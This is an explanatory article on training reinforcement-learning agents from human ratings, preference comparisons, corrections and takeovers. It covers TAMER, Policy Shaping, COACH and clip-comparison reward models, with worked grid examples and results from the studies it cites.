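# Steering a reinforcement learning agent with human comparisons, ratings and corrections instead of full demonstrations

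## Teaching an agent by judging its behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts towards actions that score higher. Normally an engineer writes the scoring rule in advance. Since the 2000s, researchers have developed methods in which a person provides some of this guidance while the program learns, by rating or correcting its actions or by comparing pieces of its behaviour. These methods are most useful for tasks that a person can judge but cannot easily demonstrate.

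Many tasks for humanoid robots are easier to judge than to demonstrate. *ROVE* (2026), a study by XPENG Robotics and three universities, trained a humanoid to erase a whiteboard and to put bread into a toaster. The robot's controller sets 50 values at every step for the joints of the body and hands. A person in motion-capture gear can control the robot, but can't feel what its hands touch, and the software maps human movement onto the robot's joints imperfectly. Even highly skilled operators hesitate or pull the hand back just after they take control, but anyone can see whether the whiteboard is clean. Robots whose bodies look nothing like a human's are even harder to demonstrate with. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave this as a reason to learn from people who can only recognise the right behaviour. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues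 (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare such a person to a sports coach, who usually can't match the athlete's performance but can still give useful guidance.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The agent is the program that learns and picks the actions. The environment is everything it acts on. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the position of every joint and the camera image, and an action is what the agent does next. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, and a segment is a short stretch of an episode. A clip is a video of a segment that a person watches.

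The agent receives a reward, a single number, after each action. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and the partial return of a segment is the sum of the rewards within it. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows its policy. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the policy would do on average in the same state.

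In symbols, the agent in state sₜ at time t takes action aₜ and receives reward rₜ. The policy π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. Writing E for the average over many episodes played with that policy:

- return: R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …
- value of a state: V(s) = E[R | s₀ = s]
- value of an action: Q(s, a) = E[R | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]
- advantage: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less, unless γ = 1. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, so the policy the agent learns depends on where the rewards come from.

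### A robot on a grid

These quantities are easy to compute in a small example. A robot crosses a grid to a goal, moving one cell up, down, left or right at a time. Each move subtracts 1 from its total reward, entering a marked cell subtracts a further 5, and reaching the goal adds 10 and ends the episode. Rewards are not discounted. The trainer knows these values, but the agent can observe only the cells and the marks, so it has to learn from the trainer which routes are good or bad.

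If no marked cells are in the way and the policy always follows a shortest path, a cell one move from the goal has value 9, because the robot loses 1 for the move and gains 10 at the goal. A cell two moves away has value 8, because the robot loses 1 and reaches a cell with value 9. Each extra move lowers the value by 1, so a cell d moves from the goal has value 10 − d.

A step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, because this policy would have taken it anyway. A step in the opposite direction earns a reward of −1 and leaves the robot one cell further from the goal, in a cell worth 10 − (d + 1). That action is worth 8 − d, compared with 10 − d for the robot's current cell. Its advantage is therefore −2, because the robot wastes one move going away and another coming back.

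Advantage depends on the policy as well as on the action. Suppose a worse policy, in one cell two moves from the goal, steps closer or steps back with equal probability, and after stepping back always returns to that cell and chooses again. Stepping closer is still worth 8 and stepping back is worth 4, so the cell is worth their average, 6. Stepping closer therefore has an advantage of +2 under this policy, compared with 0 under the better one.

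Suppose the start and the goal are in the same row, four moves apart, with a marked cell halfway between them. Going straight through the marked cell returns 10 − 4 − 5 = 1. Going around it takes two extra moves and returns 10 − 6 = 4. The detour is better, but an agent without access to the costs cannot work that out for itself.

### Learning from demonstrations

The obvious way to teach the detour is to show it. In a demonstration, a person performs the whole task for the agent to copy. On the grid, the trainer drives the robot from start to goal once, and the agent receives a list of states, each paired with the action the trainer took there. Training a policy to act as the demonstrator did is called imitation learning. It is demanding for the person, who must be able to do the whole task well using the robot's own controls.

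Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats that list as an ordinary supervised-learning problem of predicting the action from the state. It needs no reward and no practice by the agent. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2016 project that trained a small four-rotor drone to follow forest trails this way. The researchers fixed cameras to a hiker, labelled each image with the direction of walking, and trained a neural network to predict the direction from the image. The drone then flew down the trail. However, small errors can lead an agent trained this way into states the demonstrator never visited, where it makes further errors. A decade later, robotics still starts from demonstrations and still has this problem. *ROVE* reports that policies trained only on recorded demonstrations often fall short on real robots.

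Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is the best available, then trains a policy on that function by ordinary reinforcement learning. Many versions repeat a cycle of running the current policy, comparing its behaviour with the demonstrations, adjusting the estimated reward and retraining the policy. This takes a lot of compute, since each round involves solving a whole reinforcement-learning problem, but it lets the agent practise in the states that its own mistakes produce. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a demonstration as a choice, such as the choice of one route from all those the person could have driven. They assume that the person picks a route ξ with probability proportional to exp(β · r(ξ)), where r(ξ) is the route's total reward and β measures how reliably the person picks the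 best route. The agent then favours the reward functions that would have made the observed choice likely.

A choice usually fits many reward functions. A trainer who walks round the mark on the grid shows that the penalty for entering it is greater than the penalty for the two extra moves of the detour. An entry penalty of 3 or 50 would produce the same route as the true penalty of 5. The reward for arriving is equally undetermined, because 10 and 100 lead to identical paths. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists this ambiguity among the standing problems of the approach. It does no harm on a fixed map, but it starts to matter when the marks move and the only way round is ten moves long.

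### Four kinds of partial feedback

A person who cannot or will not demonstrate a whole task can still give feedback on parts of it. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) distinguish feedback that evaluates from feedback that instructs. Ratings and comparisons evaluate behaviour, leaving the agent to work out how to improve it. Corrections instruct the agent, as demonstrations do, but they start from something it has already done.

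**Evaluative feedback** is a rating, praise or punishment for something the agent did. The person presses a button or gives a mark out of ten, and the agent receives a number attached to an action, a segment or a whole episode. The trainer on the grid might press "bad" as the robot enters the marked cell. A single press can cover as little as one action, which makes it easy for the agent to learn from but tedious for the person to give. Marking a whole episode is less work, but the agent then has to find out which of its actions earned the mark, a problem called credit assignment. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a lone score has no reference point, so the person has to keep their scores consistent.

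A rating of "bad" could stand for either the reward or the advantage of a move, and methods differ in which one they use. When the robot enters the marked cell from the cell before it, the reward is −6. The advantage is only −3 if the robot otherwise acts as well as possible, because going through is worth 2 from there and going round is worth 5.

With **preference labels**, the trainer no longer has to choose a number. The trainer sees two segments and records which is better; most interfaces also accept a tie, and some let the trainer decline to compare. If the robot makes two moves over clear floor in one clip and enters the mark on one of its two moves in the other, the trainer picks the first. The partial returns are −2 and −7, but the agent receives only the two segments and the trainer's choice, not the returns or the difference of 5 between them. A label covers only the segments shown,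 which lasted one or two seconds in the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues. Labels are quick to give, but each provides little information, so the method needs many of them.

Most methods train a reward model on human feedback, because an agent cannot directly maximise a verdict on two clips. This model is a learned function that predicts how much people value a step or segment, and its predictions serve as the rewards for ordinary reinforcement learning. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, train such models from several kinds of feedback with small changes to the method. For ratings, they fit the model so that its predicted rewards over a segment add up to the person's score. For comparisons, they fit it so that the preferred segment gets the higher total. A reward model also saves people time, since the agent can practise against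 it for hundreds of hours while nobody watches.

A **correction** is a better version of part of what the agent did. The person might push a robot arm onto another path, name the action that the agent should have taken, or rewrite a faulty line of text. On the grid, the agent has driven straight through the mark, and the trainer replaces the two moves into and out of it with the four that go round. The old piece has a partial return of −7 and the new one −4. The agent receives both pieces. A method can copy the new piece as a short demonstration, or treat the pair as a preference label in which the new piece beats the old. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues do the latter, feeding corrections to the reward model as comparisons. A correction covers only the part that the person changed, and it demands more skill than a comparison because the person has to produce the better version rather than just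 pick it out.

A **takeover**, also called an intervention, is a correction made by taking control during an episode. In *ROVE*'s procedure for a real robot, a supervisor watches the policy run and pauses it when failure looks likely. An operator, who sees the robot's situation through a headset, moves their body and hands to match the robot's pose as closely as possible. The supervisor then gives the operator control, software smooths the jump between the two poses, and the operator finishes the task from that near-failure state.

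The agent receives the operator's actions and the states in which they happened. The timing of the takeover also shows when the operator thought things were going wrong, and some methods turn this directly into a penalty for what came just before. The agent does not receive the rest of its own attempt. As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, a correction made afterwards can be compared with the original attempt, whereas after a takeover one can only estimate what would have happened. If the operator takes the controls one cell before the mark, nobody sees whether the robot would have turned aside by itself.

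Takeovers vary in how much of an episode they cover. In *ROVE* the person keeps control until the end of the task, so a takeover after an early failure is close to a full demonstration from an awkward starting point. Where the person hands control back sooner, a takeover may last only a few seconds. *OHP-RL* (2026), another study of robot manipulation, notes that people usually step in only when the learner reaches a state that looks like trouble. The stretches that go well therefore get no feedback. The study also notes that the operator's actions are not necessarily the best possible.

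### What remains to be settled

People giving feedback press the wrong button, disagree with each other over the same two clips, and fumble at the controls. How much harm an error does depends on how the method uses the feedback. If an operator's hand wavers after a takeover, an agent trained to copy every motion will learn to waver. A method that uses only the moment of takeover as evidence will hardly be affected, but it also discards the good part of the operator's work.

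It is also unclear when partial feedback works better than demonstrations. Kaufmann and colleagues favour feedback because it is much easier to give, it does not require a near-expert, and an agent that only imitates struggles to outperform the person it learned from. They add that people often demonstrate something other than what they would want a machine to do. A cautious passenger, for example, may want a car to drive more gently than he drives himself. But a demonstration can carry more information than a single piece of feedback. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid that has a rug to avoid and a goal to reach. Comparing two routes that both end at the goal shows that the rug is bad but gives no information about the goal's worth, while one demonstration shows both that the rug is bad and that the goal is good. The choice should therefore depend on how well the person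 can do the task and how many judgements they could give in the time one good demonstration takes.

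## Praise and punishment while the agent acts, 2008 to 2017

The simplest way to use a trainer's button presses is to treat them as the reward. Each "good" counts as +1 and each "bad" as −1, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm maximises the total. Several projects of the 2000s worked roughly like this. Isbell and colleagues built Cobot, a program that took part in an online chat community and learned from its users' rewards. Thomaz and Breazeal had people train an agent in a virtual kitchen, where its reward was the person's signal plus one from the environment. Almost all such projects set the discount factor unusually low, mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, so that praise a few steps ahead counted for little. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone later noticed this pattern and found a good reason for it.

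### Positive reward cycles

Suppose the trainer of the grid robot gives +1 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step away. From two moves out, the robot can finish and collect 2, or it can keep stepping forward and back, gaining 0.5 per round trip. This loop is called a positive reward cycle. Without discounting, its total reward grows without limit, so no finite bonus for reaching the goal makes finishing the better choice. Discounting helps only if it is steep. With γ = 0.9, looping is worth about 2.9 and finishing 1.9, and finishing is worth more only when γ is below about 0.82.

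People often give feedback that adds up to a net reward for going in a loop. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to teach simulated dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. Each person judged single moves in random order, on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (treats). For 36 of the 39 people, the responses along a six-step loop up the path and back through the garden had a positive total, and the average total was +1.20. Seventeen people tended to reward any step that stayed on the path, even one leading away from the door, so a dog could maximise their rewards by pacing back and forth. In a second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog over eight simulated days. On the last day the dog walked the loop, and 24 of the 37 still gave it a positive total.

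People also praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone checked 46 of their own trainers and found that 45 had given more positive than negative reward, including eight whose agents played Tetris very badly.

To measure the harm, the researchers took models of 19 trainers' feedback on Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car has to rock between two hills to climb one of them. A learner maximised each model's output at a range of discount factors (γ). With γ = 1, the agents got the worst possible score on all 19 models, and all five agents that the researchers watched were going round in circles. Agents with a low γ did better at the task but collected less predicted praise.

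These trainers had taught an agent that ignored future reward, and they might have behaved differently with one that valued it. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in which 42 people trained a robot on a 30-cell grid with the discount factor, γ, set beforehand. Success fell steadily as γ rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was clear (p = 0.0006), but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 could have been due to chance. Some trainers tried to adapt, and one reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Even so, 35 of the 42 feedback models contained at least one loop in which the total feedback was positive.

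### TAMER

Setting γ to 0 removes the loops altogether, and this is what TAMER does. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, introduced the method, whose name stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the signal the trainer would give for action a in state s. At every step it does the following:

1. It computes Ĥ(s, a) for each available action.
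2. It takes the action with the highest prediction.
3. If the trainer sends a signal h, it calculates the error h − Ĥ(s, a) and adjusts the model to shrink it.
4. If no signal comes, it leaves the model alone, since the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied.

The published versions used a linear model, Ĥ(s, a) = w · f(s, a), where f lists features of the state and action and w holds their weights. The adjustment is w ← w + α(h − w · f)f, where α is a small step size. This is ordinary supervised learning, with the trainer's signals h as labels.

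The agent ignores future reward on the assumption that the trainer has already thought about the future. For example, a person who scolds the robot for entering a marked cell knows the consequences of entering it. On the grid, the agent compares a predicted +1 for stepping forward with −0.5 for stepping back, steps forward, and repeats this until it arrives. In most cases, the agent needs no separate mechanism for trying new actions, because punishment lowers the prediction for one action until another action has a higher one. But the model describes only which actions to take, not the goal, so if somebody blocks the usual route, the agent can't plan a new one from what it has learned.

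A person needs time to react, and in a fast task the agent has taken more actions by the time the signal arrives. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, therefore spread each signal over recent actions in proportion to the probability that the trainer meant each one. In Mountain Car the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, and they assumed the delay was equally likely to be any length between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a key press arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The model's prediction for the press is the average of its predictions for those steps, weighted by these percentages.

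Tetris was slow enough for a trainer to judge where each piece was placed. Nine people trained agents, and after two practice runs their agents cleared an average of about 66 lines per game by the third game. The nearest comparable learner in the literature took 120 games to reach 50 lines. But the best programs, which searched over whole policies without human help, cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. TAMER agents cleared far fewer, and most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Knox and Stone suspected that the limit came from the small fixed-size updates, or from a linear model too simple to capture the trainer's judgement.

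### Adding a programmed reward

When an engineer can write a reward function, a person's feedback can speed up early learning and the programmed reward can improve the agent's final performance. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight ways of combining the two on Mountain Car. They used feedback models from two earlier trainers, one typical and the other the best of 19, and ran each combination for 500 episodes with Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learns the action values Q(s, a).

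The best method overall used the human model only to choose actions. The agent took the action with the highest Q(s, a) + w · Ĥ(s, a), where w is now a single weight that shrank by 2% after each episode, so the human's influence halved about every 34 episodes. The agent learned Q from the programmed reward alone. A method that let the TAMER agent choose the action, with a probability that shrank in the same way, did almost as well. Adding Ĥ to the reward with a shrinking weight also worked, but feeding Ĥ to the learner as an extra input made it perform worse than it did with no human help.

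These gains depended on the starting values in Q. Sarsa(λ) by itself learned best when those values were too high, which pushes an agent to try everything. But with high starting values, steering the agent towards good actions made those actions look worse than untried ones, which kept their inflated values. Starting with low values fixed this. The experiment covered one task and two trainers, so the ranking of the eight methods may not hold elsewhere.

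### Policy Shaping

In 2013 Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, dropped the idea that feedback has a size. Their algorithm, Advise, counts "right" and "wrong" labels for each action in each state and treats them as evidence about which action is correct. Let C be the probability that a label is accurate, and Δ the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is correct is then

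C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Suppose the grid robot can go straight through the mark or around it, and exactly one choice is correct. The trainer has twice labelled the detour "right" and is accurate 80% of the time (C = 0.8). The formula gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, for the detour and 0.06 for going straight. Suppose also that the robot's own experience so far gives 0.7 for going straight and 0.3 for the detour. Advise multiplies the two probabilities for each choice and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the detour about 0.87. If C = 0.5, the trainer is guessing and the labels have no effect.

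A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the work, objected that counting labels still turns them into values. It does, but the count only affects the choice between actions in one state. The agent doesn't add up the counts along its route, so it can't accumulate praise by going in circles.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher. On their scale, the same learner without feedback scored 0 and the maximum possible score was 1. With perfect feedback after every action, Advise scored 0.77 on Pac-Man, compared with 0.54 for adding the feedback to the reward. When only 55% of the labels were accurate, Advise scored −0.01, about the same as the learner without feedback, while adding feedback to the reward scored −0.47. Advise had an advantage here because the researchers gave it the true value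 of C and kept the other methods on settings tuned for perfect feedback. With labels on half the actions and 80% accuracy, a version of Knox and Stone's action-choice method scored 0.25 on Pac-Man, compared with 0.13 for Advise.

Human teachers did better than a simulated one. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) set C to 0.7 and had 26 people judge recorded Pac-Man games. On the harder of two boards, agents averaged 354 points without a teacher, 372 with a simulated teacher and 413 with the human labels. The simulated teacher knew one winning strategy and marked every departure from it as wrong, whereas people accepted several good ways to play. People also stayed silent on about 30% of the actions. Telling them that Pac-Man would take silence as approval made their labels less useful, and agents averaged 371 points on the same board.

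### The same step, praised and punished

Cederborg and colleagues' teachers all watched the same recordings, so they had no improving learner to respond to. TAMER and Policy Shaping both assume that a learner's progress doesn't affect the feedback people give. TAMER fits one predicted signal to each state and action, and Policy Shaping gives each label the same chance of being accurate throughout. There were already hints that people's feedback does change as the learner improves. In Ho and colleagues' second experiment, praise for correct steps shrank as the dog improved, and in the Tetris study feedback dropped sharply after the third game. But tired trainers would also give less feedback, so these declines may not have been responses to the learner's progress.

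In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) designed an experiment whose results tiredness could not explain. They recruited people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell quickly without crossing green ones. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them. After every step, the person gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward), with "do nothing" at 0.

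Each person saw three episodes. In the first two, the dog behaved according to its label, and in the third, every dog took the alright route. The researchers compared the feedback for the first step of the third episode, where every dog took the same action from the same cell.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

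People tended to reward the step when it improved on the dog's past behaviour and to punish it otherwise. The bad-dog group differed reliably from the other two groups (p < 0.01), which did not differ reliably from each other. If feedback depended only on the state and the action, the three averages would differ only by chance. No single value of Ĥ(s, a) can fit a step that earns praise early in training and punishment later. However, individual responses varied widely, and the positive average for bad dogs was only just significant.

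MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people's feedback resembles the advantage, which changes as the policy does. Suppose the grid robot starts three moves from the goal, with a marked cell right in front of it:

- Going straight through the mark takes three moves and returns 10 − 3 − 5 = 2.
- Going round one side takes seven moves because of a wall, and returns 3.
- Going round the other side takes five moves and returns 5.

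While the robot always goes through the mark, its starting cell is worth 2, so the seven-move route has an advantage of 3 − 2 = +1. Once the robot learns the five-move route, the cell is worth 5 and the seven-move route has an advantage of 3 − 5 = −2. The advantage of the best route shrinks from +3 to 0, which would explain why trainers praise a well-trained agent less.

The match with the virtual dogs is imperfect. When a dog that always takes the alright route takes it again, the advantage is exactly 0, yet people punished this at least as much as they punished a good dog's lapse. They may have been comparing the dog's choice with the route they wanted as well as with its past behaviour.

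### COACH

If feedback is an estimate of the advantage, an agent can use it directly to change its policy. MacGlashan and colleagues developed a method for this called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). In an actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy and the critic is a second learned function that estimates how much better or worse each action went than expected. COACH replaces the learned critic with the trainer's feedback.

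The derivation starts from a standard result about policies with adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. Write J for the expected return and d(s) for how often the policy visits state s. The direction in which to change θ to increase J is

∇J = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a)

where ∇ means the rate of change with respect to θ. The probabilities π(a | s) in a state always add up to 1, so their rates of change add up to 0. Subtracting V(s) from every Q(s, a) in that state therefore leaves the sum unchanged, and the advantage A(s, a) can take the place of Q(s, a).

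An agent that follows its own policy meets each state and action with frequency d(s)π(a | s). Dividing by π(a | s) corrects for the fact that it tries some actions more often than others. With the trainer's feedback f in place of the advantage, and a learning rate α, the change after each step is

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. In the grid example, trying the seven-move route early earns +1 and raises its probability, while trying it later earns −2 and lowers it. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change improves. The trainer can't see the policy's probabilities and has to guess them by watching the agent.

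The real-time version adds two features. It applies each signal to the action of d steps earlier, because people take roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions, so that one signal can affect several of them:

e ← λe + ∇π(aₜ₋d | sₜ₋d) / π(aₜ₋d | sₜ₋d)

θ ← θ + α · f · e

The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how slowly the record fades.

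The researchers tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The trainer held a game controller with buttons for +1, −1 and +4. The delay was six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. For +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so an action's share of the credit halved in under half a second. For +4, λ was 0.9999 and halving took nearly four minutes, so one press could reward a long sequence of actions.

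The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. Three were simple reactions to a pink ball, such as following it. For the fourth, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and then turn away from it, and separately to do the same with a cylinder. So when both were present, the robot drove back and forth between them. For the fifth, the trainer lured the robot to the cylinder with the ball and pressed +4 when it arrived. The robot then drove to the cylinder without the ball.

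TAMER learned the three simple behaviours on the same robot but failed at the other two, and it kept forgetting what it had learned. MacGlashan and colleagues set up a case to show why. They used many rapid presses to teach the robot to stay still near the ball, and they taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer rewarded this with a single press, it drove forward. The single press was smaller than the signal TAMER had learned to predict, so the model lowered its prediction for staying still until it fell below the one for driving forward. Under COACH, any positive signal strengthens the action.

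The robot test shows what each update rule can do, but it gives little evidence of how ordinary users would fare. The only trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, who deliberately used the kind of feedback COACH is built for, and the results are descriptions rather than repeated measurements. COACH would have trouble with a person who praises every step along the path, because equal praise for all the actions in a state cancels out on average, and the agent would learn nothing from it about which way to go.

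### What later work kept

*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2015) returned to positive reward cycles with six experiments on how trainers' tendency to praise interacts with discounting and with whether a task has an end. Ho, Cushman and colleagues again tested whether teachers use praise as an incentive or as a message about the action, and concluded in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* that they use it as a message. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) replaced Griffith's table of label counts with a neural network, so that a label for one state also affects the agent's choices in similar states. In simulation, this version matched or beat the alternatives on average.

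TAMER's learned model of a person's judgement also closely resembles the reward models that researchers train on comparisons of clips. Agents trained with those reward models do maximise long-term reward, and people's reaction time doesn't matter because they judge recorded clips. The idea of scoring behaviour against what the agent could have done returned in 2022, when researchers began to model preferences between clips by regret, the return that a segment loses compared with acting optimally. In the 2026 robot studies *ROVE* and *OHP-RL*, people still respond while the agent acts, but by taking over the controls.

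## Choosing between short clips, 2011 to 2017

An agent trained with TAMER or COACH improves only while a trainer watches it, and the trainer's signals must be a suitable size. From 2011, several groups gave trainers the easier job of judging which of two pieces of behaviour was better. By 2017, a few hours of these judgements were enough to train an agent on a task that takes thousands of hours of practice.

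### Why comparing is easier than scoring

A reward function needs numbers, which are often arbitrary. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, cite a simulated medical treatment whose designers set the reward for the patient's death at −60. The figure has no medical basis, yet it affects how much risk the learned treatment will accept in exchange for a smaller tumour. In football, a corner is better than a throw-in and worse than a goal, but nobody can say by how much. Chess experts' annotations, from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, rank moves without measuring how much each one changes the chance of winning.

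Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for simulated robots. But a doctor may be unable to rank two cancer treatments if one shrinks the tumour more but is also more toxic. Fürnkranz and colleagues allow such pairs to stay unranked. A method that turns comparisons into a reward can't leave them unranked, because giving each step a single number puts every pair in some order.

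### Ranking whole attempts

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) applied human comparisons to robots intended for swarms. People usually don't know what a single robot in a swarm should do, because the goal concerns the whole group, and they could hardly demonstrate it. They can still see which of two attempts went better.

The method groups similar sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes each attempt by a list μ, which gives the fraction of the attempt that the robot spent in each cluster. The attempt's score is w · μ, where w holds one weight per cluster. The method looks for small weights for which each preferred attempt scores at least 1 point higher than the attempt it beat, with a penalty for each comparison that falls short of that margin. The robot then tries variations on its best policy without the person watching. It adds a bonus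 to a variation's score for visiting clusters that earlier attempts had not, and shows the person the variation with the highest total.

In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after showing 39 policies on average, while a search that used the rankings without a learned score needed 140. The learned score reduced the number of policies the robot had to show because it tried 70 on its own for each one it showed. When the researchers fitted the score to the robot's neural network weights instead of its behaviour, the robot learned very little, because a tiny change in the weights can send it down a different corridor.

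A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) replaced the bonus with an estimate of how useful each attempt would be to show. Many settings of the weights w fit the person's answers so far. For each setting, the method takes the higher of the new attempt's score and the best earlier attempt's score, then averages the results over all the settings. It takes the higher score because the robot can keep the earlier attempt if the person dislikes the new one. Suppose two settings are equally plausible and the best earlier attempt scores 5 under both. A new attempt that also scores 5 under both has a usefulness of 5. A new attempt that scores 9 under one and 1 under the other has a usefulness of (9 + 5) / 2 = 7, so the robot shows that one, even though its own average score is also 5.

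The researchers tested this on Mountain Car and on a simulated 12-month cancer treatment in which the agent sets the drug dose. After 15 rankings, the agents performed as well as inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert's complete demonstration. The features in this work also came from clustering the agent's own data, although Christiano and colleagues later described them as hand-coded.

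In these experiments, the attempts were ranked by a scripted teacher, a program that replaces the human and computes its answers from a known goal. In the maze, it preferred the attempt that came closer to the exit or reached it sooner. The tests therefore show that a few dozen correct rankings can be enough, but they don't show that people would rank correctly. Akrour and colleagues also suspected that a person might like or dislike only a fragment of an attempt, in which case ranking the whole attempt wouldn't show which fragment mattered.

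### Snippets from a shared starting point

Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, asked an expert to compare pairs of short runs from the same state, most of them about 10 steps long. Their method assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the run that looks more like it. If d₁ and d₂ are the expected distances between each run and what the target policy would have done from that state, the expert picks the first run with probability Φ((d₂ − d₁) / σ). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1, and σ sets how often the expert errs on close pairs. The learner searches for the target policy directly, without estimating a reward.

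Wilson and colleagues' program also chose which questions to ask. In the simpler of their two methods, called query by disagreement, the program draws two policies that both fit the answers so far and runs them from a possible starting state. It asks the expert to compare the runs only if they differ enough. The second method estimates how much the answer to each possible question would change the probabilities the program assigns to policies, then asks the question with the largest expected change. This takes about ten times as much computation.

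On Mountain Car, matching the results of 50 questions chosen by the second method took more than 500 random ones. Random questions often showed two runs that were hard to tell apart. Choosing the questions helped only slightly on two other tasks, which involved a swinging two-link robot and a bicycle. On the robot task, 25 random questions were enough, so there was little room to improve.

These experiments had favourable conditions. The scripted teacher answered exactly as the method assumed, and the policies had at most 100 adjustable numbers, attached to hand-picked features. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state. None of these conditions holds for a video game with raw images as input.

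### Three processes at once

Christiano and colleagues brought comparisons to neural networks with far more parameters, including ones that play Atari games from the screen image. They trained a reward model on comparisons of clips, and three processes ran side by side:

1. The agent acts, receives a predicted reward from the reward model at each step, and adjusts its policy to collect more of it.
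2. The software picks pairs of segments from the agent's episodes and sends them to a person. The person chooses one, declares a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. The reward model trains on the stored answers, and the agent receives the updated model.

The processes run asynchronously, so the reward keeps changing while the agent trains, as the model improves. The researchers therefore chose policy-gradient algorithms, the family that includes COACH, because they cope well with a changing reward.

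Clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the simulated robots and 1.7 seconds, or 25 steps, for the Atari games. The researchers based these lengths on how long people took to judge clips. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length. Longer clips provided more information per question but less per frame, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time had begun to grow proportionally. Because judgements were quick, they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had, using less than ten times as much human time.

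### From a choice to a reward

The reward model has to turn choices between clips into a number for each step. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person's choice depends on the two partial returns, through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Let R̂₁ and R̂₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards in clips 1 and 2. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P = exp(R̂₁) / (exp(R̂₁) + exp(R̂₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R̂₂ − R̂₁))

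Only the difference between the sums matters, just as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings determines the chance that one beats the other.

The two-move grid clips have partial returns of −2 and −7, and only the second clip enters the mark. If the reward model has learned the true rewards, the probability that the trainer prefers the first clip is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵), or 0.993.

Training adjusts the model until its probabilities fit the answers. The measure of fit is the cross-entropy loss, which for one answer is

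loss = −[μ₁ log P + μ₂ log(1 − P)]

If the trainer chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they chose clip 2, the values swap, and for a tie both are ½. The software discards "can't tell" answers. When the trainer picks the clear floor, the loss is −log 0.993, or about 0.007. A model that predicts the same reward for every move gives P = 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, so training moves it away from equal predictions.

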